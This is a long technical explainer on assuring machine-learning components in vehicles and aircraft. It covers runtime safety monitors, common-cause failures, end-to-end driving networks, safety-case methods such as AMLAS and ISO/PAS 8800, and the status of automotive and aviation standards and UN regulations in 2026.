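A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate states that break no safety rule from states that are actually safe, meaning that the vehicle can continue to satisfy the rule. The switch has to happen while the vehicle is still in a safe state.

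Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, up to 0.3 seconds can pass before the car slows down. A faulty network could be accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time. The car would then cover 6.1 metres, reach 20.9 metres per second and need another 27.3 metres to stop:

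6.1 + 27.3 = 33.4 metres.

The switch must therefore happen at least 33.4 metres from the obstacle. If the rule is set at 25 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at about 26 mph.

Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, which leaves the onboard computer little to do but becomes very difficult for complex vehicles. Or the computer can repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switch to it just before it would fail. The simulation gets less reliable the further ahead it runs. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a more cautious version, which uses reachability analysis and switches if any position the vehicle could reach overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. With either method, engineers also need a safe state for the manoeuvre to end in, such as stopping for a car or circling for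 an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air.

Switching too early also causes trouble. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

The rule for handing control back needs the same care. If the learned controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may cause the same danger again, and control can alternate rapidly between it and the backup. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They propose returning control to the network and retraining it during operation to correct the behaviour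 that caused the switch. Retraining doesn't affect the Simplex guarantee, which does not depend on the network, but test results for the old network no longer apply.

### When one cause defeats both

Take a network that fails once in 100 demands and a monitor that catches 99% of failures. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the cause of the failure, a dangerous failure gets through once in 10,000 demands:

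0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.

Now suppose that 5% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a blinded camera that both of them use. The monitor catches none of those and 99% of the rest:

0.01 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95 × 10⁻⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

The result is six times worse, and a better monitor hardly improves it.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Monitor catches 99% of the others | Monitor catches 99.9% of the others |
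|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

Money would therefore be better spent on giving the monitor its own sensor than on making the monitor ten times better. The calculation also assumes that the backup always works. If the backup fails once in every 100 takeovers, the total in the 5% case rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

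A team can avoid estimating the common share by measuring the catch rate on failures that occur naturally. In the 5% case, it would find that the monitor catches 94% of failures rather than 99%. But showing a catch rate of 99% with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch about 300 failures in a row, and a network that fails once in 100 demands needs about 30,000 demands to produce them. Teams can create failures artificially to save time, but the result then covers only the causes they thought of.

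### Detecting inputs outside the domain

Some monitors check whether the network can handle its input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a European car's sign detector to show that inputs can cause problems for different reasons. A Chinese road sign lies outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images may include too few examples. The sign detector may also fail on a well-represented sign because training went badly. An out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to detect this last problem because it looks for inputs that differ from the training data.

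*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted approach. Another flags images with unusual brightness, colour saturation or level of detail. The third compares values in the network's last layer with those recorded during correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

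| Monitor | Network wrong, image rejected | Network wrong, image accepted | Network right, image rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Permitted approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught just under half of the errors, far below the 99% in the worked example. Even this overstates how well they detect errors, because they rejected 40.8% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% that rejecting the same share at random would have caught. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

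The first monitor should reject any image from outside the permitted approach, even if the network happens to get it right, so these rejections should not count against it. Dario and colleagues also chose simple methods to illustrate their classification, and counted a detection as wrong unless its box closely matched the true outline. They conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

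They then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor that used its internal values caught only about 6% of those errors. The noise affected both the network's output and the values the monitor relied on, so this is a measured case of a common cause. The image-property monitor, which does not use the network, rejected all of these images. In heavy fog, it rejected far too many images, about 95%, although the network was right on 71%. Under moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors.

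Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote the UK's defence science laboratory a template for arguing the safety of such monitors. It has separate guards for the environment, the health of the equipment and the system's behaviour, and the team must justify why the guards together are sufficient. This step matters because each of Dario and colleagues' monitors missed most errors on the ordinary test images.

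### The price of false alarms

Adjusting a detector's threshold to catch more abnormal inputs also makes it flag more normal ones. Researchers often set the threshold to catch 95% of abnormal inputs, then report the share of normal inputs flagged. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses this measure for systems trained by trial and error, and notes that a detector with no useful information would flag about 95% of normal inputs. For one of its nine kinds of disturbance, one detector had the fewest false alarms, but another best separated normal from abnormal inputs overall. A team therefore has to decide whether false alarms, delay or overall accuracy matters most before it picks a detector.

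A monitor with even a 5% false-alarm rate would be useless if every alarm triggered the backup, because at ten images a second the vehicle would get a false alarm about every two seconds. If the monitor waited for three flagged images in a row, independent false alarms would trigger the backup only about every 14 minutes, but the monitor would react at least 0.2 seconds later to a real problem. False alarms from successive images are rarely independent, so the real interval could be much shorter. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) frames the tradeoff as one between average detection delay and average time between false alarms.

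An unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its supporting equipment and does not act when a part has failed. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system can only prevent collisions if pilots leave it on, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to turn it off. An unnecessary reopening of lift doors is less serious, because it delays passengers by a few seconds and they can take the stairs.

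### One network from sensors to action

In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving command. Some recent versions, such as Waymo's EMMA and the research system SimLingo, are vision-language-action models. These combine camera images with written or spoken language and can produce a written explanation along with the action.

These designs remove the separate perception output on which many of the requirements in earlier sections depend.

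| Requirement with separate perception | What remains in an end-to-end design |
|---|---|
| Miss the sign in at most 10% of images | Nothing to count, because the network does not report signs |
| Confirm a sign after six detections out of twelve | No detections for the rule to use |
| Keep the position error for lane markings below 0.66 metres | No reported position to compare with the true one |
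| Keep perception errors within a limit that the controller can tolerate | No boundary at which to check the limit |
| Keep the car in its lane | Unchanged, because testers can measure it on the whole car |

A purely end-to-end system also has no separate perception output for a perception error model to describe. Engineers must assign the whole permitted failure probability to one network instead of dividing it among parts. Failures are harder to investigate too. After the Tempe crash, investigators could list how the software had classified the pedestrian at each moment, but a purely end-to-end system would have recorded only images and commands.

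Language adds its own hazards. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a model may brake for objects that do not exist or fail to detect a pedestrian. A passenger may also give a dangerous instruction, such as telling the car to reverse when someone is behind it. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), current driving benchmarks measure safety and comfort but not failures to reason correctly or follow instructions.

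### Four ways to restore the missing evidence

Developers can train the network to report objects and lanes as well as choose an action. Testers can measure these auxiliary outputs as they would a separate detector's, but the action need not depend on them. The network might report a pedestrian correctly and still drive on, or brake for one it did not report. Written explanations have the same weakness, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that they can conceal how the network actually chose its action. A team that relies on auxiliary outputs must also test whether the actions agree with them.

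An external monitor avoids this problem because it does not use the network's interpretation of the scene. A radar and a simple braking rule can form a Simplex arrangement around an end-to-end driving network. They protect against hitting large objects ahead, but the radar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red.

A team can instead rely entirely on system-level evidence and judge the vehicle by how it drives. This is the most direct evidence available, but it has the limits of black-box testing described earlier. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case of this kind for SimLingo. It lists five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and examines what would happen if a function failed in each situation. The main branches of the argument concern rejecting dangerous instructions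 and accepting safe ones.

The structure helps an analyst find hazards that come from instructions. It helps much less with perception, where the stated function is only that SimLingo processes camera information "properly", which is not quantified. The case also covers only simulated driving.

Zheng and colleagues prefer to restore the boundary, using the explicit scene description and perception contract mentioned earlier. In their October 2026 proposal, large models help build the description but never control the vehicle directly. For each pedestrian, the description would include the supporting evidence and how long the report is valid. The perception system would have to report "unknown" when it cannot meet its contract. After replacing a perception model, engineers would mainly need to check that the new one meets the same contract.

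Zheng and colleagues concede that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the description, the planner can reason perfectly and still hit her. Their design therefore still needs a reliable detector, but it gives testers a point at which to measure the detector's reliability. For safety analysis, this is the strongest of the four responses because it replaces one vague claim about driving with several that a team can check separately. It is still a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues have not shown that a car built this way would drive as well as an end-to-end one.

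### The case for end-to-end designs

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that the boundary between modules causes errors. A list of objects might record a pedestrian's position and speed but omit that she is looking at her phone and about to step off the kerb. In Tempe, the system lost the pedestrian's position history at such a boundary, between classification and prediction. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the standard argument that a single network reduces dependence between modules and lets developers improve perception, decisions and control together. Training can then focus on the perception errors that change how the car drives.

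Developers have published some support for this approach. In late 2025, Nvidia introduced Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that produces a short chain of written reasoning with its planned path. Nvidia reported that the model's planning accuracy in difficult cases was up to 12% better than that of a version that produced only the path. This is evidence for adding reasoning to an end-to-end model, but it doesn't show that end-to-end models drive more safely than modular ones. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tests how camera disturbances affect vision-language driving models, including the later Alpamayo-1.5, and describes the reliability of such models in real driving as still unclear.

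Waymo has the longest driverless record. In December 2025 it described a system that it can train end to end, but that also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads and checks proposed paths on board. Its cars are therefore not a clear example of a pure end-to-end design, and their low crash rates cannot show whether a car would be as safe without those outputs and checks.

The argument for end-to-end designs mainly concerns how well a car can drive, but a safety case must also show how often it fails. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* finds that most public work reports better benchmark results and offers no guarantees. It suggests, as a compromise, using a language model during training but leaving it out of the vehicle's control loop. The smaller network that remains might be easier to test, but it would still have no separate perception output.

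A developer who chooses an end-to-end network can still decide how much to rely on it for each hazard. If the car also has an independent radar and braking rule, the network could miss a stopped lorry fairly often without causing a crash. The radar and braking rule don't protect against driving past a no-entry sign, so the network alone would have to meet the full limit for that hazard.

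## Writing the safety case under engineering standards

However a developer divides the work between the network and its safeguards, other people have to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. Developers write a safety case to explain to them which hazard each test concerned and what else must be true for the result to matter. Test reports alone will not convince them, because the reports don't include that explanation.

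### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the component confirms the sign in at least 99.98% of taxi operations". Evidence is anything a reviewer can inspect that bears on a claim, such as a test result, a proof or a maintenance record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually divides a broad claim into narrower ones. Context defines the claim's terms, such as which airports and software version it covers. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

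Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of diagram symbols. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that divides it is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". AMLAS, the York method, supplies argument patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for a team to fill in. The patterns save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

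In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein sort defeaters by the part of the argument they put in doubt. For the aircraft's sign detector, a missed sign in service is a reason to doubt the claim itself. A mislabelled recording is a reason to doubt the evidence. If the team filmed every approach in summer, that is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. The recordings and labels may all be correct, but the claim may still be false because the sun is lower in winter.

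### From system claim to test result

Here is a short argument for the sign detector. The limits come from Pai's analysis, and the software version and test result are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| System claim | In its operational design domain, the braking system leaves the crew without an alert with a probability of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| Argument | The camera, detector, controller and warning system form a single chain, so the total is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, and each has a share of the limit |
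| Component claim | The component fails to confirm a no-entry sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations |
| Context | Named airports, stated weather, taxiing at up to 30 knots, software version 3.2 |
| Assumptions | A four-hour flight passes two signs, and the pilot reacts within three seconds |
| Evidence | 15,000 independent approaches, drawn at random from service conditions, all with a confirmation in time |

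The test supports the component claim at 95% confidence. The system claim also requires a separate claim and evidence for each of the camera, controller and warning system. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of five such claims should be only about 77% sure that all five are true, if the doubts are unrelated. Safety cases often join claims with "therefore" without showing this loss of confidence.

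Suppose the team recorded all 15,000 approaches between April and September. The test report is still accurate, but the approaches do not represent service conditions, and recording more in summer would not help. The team could film in winter, restrict the alert to summer, or give the aircraft another way to find signs. Each of these changes a different row of the table, so a written argument helps the team see its options.

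### AMLAS from requirements to deployment

The five AMLAS stages after scoping produce the rest of the component's safety case. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a stop-sign detector for a car. The scoping stage gives it three requirements:

- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- It must report a stop sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
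- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames a second, even a 1% false-alarm rate per frame produces a false stop-sign detection every ten seconds on average, so the car must not brake on the basis of one detection alone.

| Stage | Claim it supports | Main artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements capture what the component must do | Model requirements, validation results |
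| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, a log of how the team made them |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model soundly, and it meets its requirements on internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use | Verification results, justification of the verification data |
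| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, integration test results |

In the requirements stage, the team translates the component's requirements into measures that machine learning engineers can use. AMLAS calls for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, meaning performance when conditions vary. Paterson and colleagues replace the three stop-sign requirements with a single score, mean average precision, and require at least 0.90. The score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real signs, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. For robustness, the score must stay at 0.90 or above across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.

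A passing score doesn't guarantee that the detector meets the requirements the score replaces. A detector that finds 90% of the signs in a test, with accurate boxes and no false alarms, scores about 0.90 and passes, although the first requirement was 95%. Paterson and colleagues do require the team to show, through expert review or simulation, that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements, and they note that a single threshold is rarely enough. Keeping three separate limits would be simpler and would let a reviewer see which one the detector fails.

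In the data stage, the team has to show that its data are relevant (similar to what the system will meet in service), accurate (correctly labelled), balanced (with enough examples of each class) and complete (covering the conditions in the robustness requirement). The team then creates separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification.

The last dataset must be separate because, in the learning stage, developers usually train many candidate models and choose among those that pass the internal tests. Suppose that 50 candidates all find 95% of signs in the long run, and the team tests each on 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best will typically score about 96.5% through luck alone, then drop back to about 95% on new images.

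People who did not develop the model should collect the verification data. Paterson and colleagues want them to look for failures and include more difficult cases than the system would normally meet. This helps find weaknesses, but a team that also needs a failure rate must reweight the results or draw a second, random sample. If a safety case uses the raw results for both purposes, at least one of its claims is probably wrong.

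In the deployment stage, the team checks that the model still works on the car's computer. In the example, the car needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision. This may change some of the model's outputs, so the team repeats its verification tests on that computer. The team goes through this stage again for every update.

Monitoring also belongs to this stage, and it covers more than the model's accuracy. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS safety case for software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In clinical use, the software correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that nobody had identified during design. That case would have counted as a success in an accuracy figure. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, which comes before anything in the table.

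### One requirement followed to its test

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for artificial intelligence in cars, to the same stop-sign detector. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, published this worked example. Hawkins also led the AMLAS guidance, so the example shows how the specification and the guidance fit together but is not an independent test of either.

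The requirement on fog passes through five steps:

1. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
2. From that limit, the expected number of signs and the car's braking distance, the team derives the 95% requirement for signs within 80 metres.
3. The team turns this into a score of at least 0.90, to hold in every level of fog from none to high.
4. It collects about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign on German roads, sets aside a fifth of each class for internal testing, and adds artificial fog, rain and glare where real examples are lacking.
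5. It adds more and more artificial haze to the verification images until the score falls below 0.90.

The chosen model scored at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. Completing the argument requires converting that level into visibility in metres and comparing it with the thickest fog in the operational design domain, but Hawkins doesn't make the conversion. He also states that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the test compares it only with the 0.90 threshold.

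If the model meets its requirement only in thin fog, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the model's developers to report the limitation to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team could forbid driving in thicker fog or pay for a sensor that fog affects less. Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

The example supplies several defeaters that a reviewer could raise.

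| Choice in the example | Reason for doubt | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| German images for a car on UK roads | Removing signs that the UK doesn't use adds no British ones, and German signs mostly stand on the other side of the road | A test on UK roads |
| A different camera from the car's | Cameras with equal resolution can differ in contrast and mounting height | The same scenes filmed with both cameras |
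| Artificial fog in training and testing | If similar formulas produced both, the network may have learned the formula | Images in real fog of measured thickness |
| Rare wildlife signs merged into one class | The data requirement was an equal number of images of every sign | An analysis of whether confusing those signs matters |
| At least one image for every possible combination of conditions | The six listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, and the dataset has about 1,200 images per class | A justified list of the combinations that matter |

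Some of the 1,728 combinations cannot occur, such as strong glare in thick fog, but even if only half could, there would be fewer than two images for each.

Requirements also need unambiguous wording. In Hawkins's version of the false-alarm requirement, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where no sign exists. A developer could read this as permission to report a false sign in 99% of frames, and two people who read it differently could both sign off the same test plan. Paterson and colleagues' version makes the intended limit of 1% clear.

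### What each standard covers

No single standard covers a whole vehicle with a learned component. A team usually has to combine several, and its safety case has to show that together they cover every hazard.

| Standard | Scope | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards in road vehicles from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | How well a system performs when nothing is broken |
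| ISO 21448 | Hazards from insufficiencies of the intended function, where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings | Faults, and functions such as engine control |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in road vehicles, judged by their effect on the vehicle | The vehicle's hazard analysis, and the development of AI outside the vehicle |
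| UL 4600 | The safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision | A guarantee that compliance is enough |
| DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) | The process of developing aircraft software and tracing code to requirements | Behaviour learned from data |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Development of learned components for aircraft and air traffic systems | Components that keep learning in service, the two strictest assurance levels, security and human factors |

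*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the two older standards to AI. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers components that need no awareness of the road, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for the document to set detailed limits, so it gives principles for writing an assurance argument for each project. It also includes a section on re-evaluating that argument while the vehicles are in use.

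UL 4600 also puts the argument first. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and lists many topics for the team to consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and expects teams to add their own topics, so answering every listed item is not enough. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) finds ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for the higher levels of driving automation, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a specification for automated driving, to fill the gap.

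DO-178C relies on tracing code to requirements, which reviewers cannot do with learned weights, so a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a separate standard for aviation. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), conventional software will stay under the existing guidelines. The new standard will cover the "ML constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. This is closer to Pai's component than to the network alone.

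The standard's first issue will allow only supervised models that do not change after training, at assurance level C or below. That excludes the fully autonomous version of Dmitriev and colleagues' taxiing system. A manufacturer that wanted to certify it would have to agree on another method with the certification authority.

The draft also treats failure differently from Pai. SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A correct sign detector may then still miss one image in ten. Engineers used to conventional software could easily take "correct" to mean more than meeting a threshold.

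### The status of the standards in October 2026

Most of these documents are changing, so a safety case should name the edition it follows.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. In July 2025, ISO listed the software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), for revision. On 14 October 2026, it opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management and confidence in software tools. The draft still excludes the performance of a system that works as built, so the new edition will leave wrong answers from such a system to ISO 21448, last published in 2022.

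ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which needs less formal agreement than a full International Standard. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two proposals for new PAS documents to succeed it. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full standards instead, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are planned to cover specific methods such as machine learning. ISO has also started two technical reports, one on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples and one on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety. Until the new standards appear, the 2024 text remains the one to use.

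UL 4600 is in its third edition, published in March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the main addition was coverage of autonomous lorries.

In aviation, DO-178C remains in use, and EUROCAE is still running courses on its European equivalent. The first ballot on the machine learning standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The working group then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with the worked examples due in mid-2027. A developer who relies on the draft today may have to rewrite parts of the safety case and will have few official examples to follow.

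### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP accident model, criticised the safety-case approach as a whole in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, since an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Hazard analysis has the opposite aim, to find ways the system could hurt someone. Leveson also pointed out that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other ways of regulating safety.

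In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

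A learned component can require a lot of paperwork. AMLAS has 18 activities and 36 lettered artefacts, from the system's safety requirements to the final deployment argument. A team can produce all of them and still leave a gap between a score of 0.90 and a requirement of 95%. The published applications show that engineers can use the method on real projects, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues describe their own evaluation as still under way.

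Supporters of safety cases reply that authors should have to argue against their own case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that authors search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved each one. A later reviewer can then see which doubts the team considered and judge the answers. For the stop-sign detector, "the artificial fog may not resemble real fog" would stay in the document as an open defeater until somebody produced the real-fog images.

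This helps only if the list contains difficult entries. Authors tend to think of doubts they can already answer, and a long list of minor ones can look rigorous, so independent reviewers should write some of the defeaters. Independence alone is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not checked the work properly. Reviewers also need access to the raw data, enough time, and the power to withhold approval without losing the next contract. A company can test its reviewers by planting a few errors in a draft, such as a test result from the wrong software version, and counting how many they find.

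Leveson's criticism is strongest where the safety case replaces the analysis or is written after the design is finished. It gives less reason to abandon safety cases for learned components. The usual alternative is to check compliance with detailed rules, but standards bodies haven't yet been able to write them, and people can fill in a checklist just as uncritically. The sensible course is to do the hazard analysis first, using a method designed to find what could go wrong, and then use the safety case to show the reasoning to people who want to find flaws in it.

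### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer with limited time learns more by following one hazard all the way down than by checking that every document exists. These questions help:

1. Which test result supports the claim about this hazard, and do the units match at each step? A limit per flight hour, a limit per taxi operation and a miss rate per image are different quantities.
2. If the team replaced several requirements with one score, which detectors would pass the score and fail a requirement?
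3. Did the tests use the exact version that will run in service, with the same weights at the same precision?
4. Who chose the verification data, and had the developers seen any of it when they selected the model?
5. Does the dataset reflect how often each condition occurs, or did the team fill it with difficult cases? Which claims depend on the answer?
6. What test result would have led the team to reject the system, and did they write it down before the test?
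7. Which defeaters remain open, and who decided that the system could be used anyway? An empty list more often means a poor search than a perfect system.
8. Which hazards does each standard leave to another document, and where is that document?
9. What event in service would reopen the safety case, and who has the authority to stop operation while the team revises it?

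## How regulators and policymakers define assurance

A safety case must also satisfy the authorities that can legally keep a product off the market, and they do not all assess the same thing. A road vehicle authority can approve a car without separately examining its pedestrian detector, while Europe's aviation regulator has proposed detailed requirements for how developers train a neural network. The table compares six regimes.

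| Regime | Object judged | Main evidence | Access to the inside | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Driving system in its vehicle, and the manufacturer | Safety case, audits, tests, reports from service | Through audits and the manufacturer's documents | National approval authority |
| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | The same | The same | The same | Each country, under its own law |
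| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Vehicle, and the company responsible for it | Safe and legal driving | The draft principles rely on observable behaviour | Secretary of State for Transport |
| European aviation proposal | AI-based system and its learned parts | Records of data, training and testing; human factors | Yes, through development records and explanations | Aviation authority |
| EU AI Act | AI system, including safety components of products | Risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy | Data, and the model itself as a last resort | Independent assessor for most regulated products |
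| US medical-device rules | Device, for a stated medical use | Test performance, data and model descriptions | Descriptions, not normally the weights | Food and Drug Administration |

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation for vehicles that drive themselves. The two share most of their technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both apply to any system that can perform the whole driving task within its operational design domain, even if it sometimes hands control back to a driver. Adaptive cruise control and similar aids stay under separate rules.

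Manufacturers have four main duties:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life, and have it audited.
2. Write a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.
3. Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible.
4. Monitor vehicles in service, and investigate and report events that affect safety.

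The vehicle must also record data that investigators can use after an accident.

None of these duties sets a maximum failure rate. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global technical regulation. The draft does require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no manufacturer can guarantee. In practice the standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, and somebody has to judge what is unreasonable. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

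The authority therefore assesses the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. Under draft guidance indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, it would check that the company's safety policy recognises the risks of its work, assigns responsibility for safety and describes how the company involves staff in a safety culture. These checks can identify a careless company, but they don't measure how often its cars fail to detect pedestrians.

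The authority may also order tests of its own. They will be too few to measure a low failure rate, but they can show whether the manufacturer's evidence is trustworthy. Suppose a company reports thousands of successful simulated runs, and the authority repeats 30 of them, chosen at random, on a track. If the simulator was wrong about 10% of the runs, the chance that the authority finds at least one wrong result is

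1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96.

Thirty successes would be little evidence that a failure rate is as low as one in a million, but good evidence that the simulator is wrong in fewer than a tenth of runs.

Neither set of rules is specifically about machine learning. A separate UN working group is compiling definitions, uses and literature on AI in vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the group's reference document for submission in June 2027. Until then, a manufacturer must take requirements for a learned detector from other sources, such as the ISO documents on road vehicles.

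### When the UN rules take effect

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation would enter into force in roughly one month. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated this estimate in July. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) gave an expected date of late 2026 or early 2027. The confusion comes partly from treating two legal instruments as one.

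UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The United Nations (2026) sent these members formal notice of the text on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. A status report of 17 November, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the date as 28 January 2027, which is six months after the UN received the text and two days short of six months after the notice. The regulation is therefore due to take effect in late January 2027, and the one-month figure is wrong.

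The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The agreement's committee established the regulation at the June meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member is expected to start that process and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot adopt the text.

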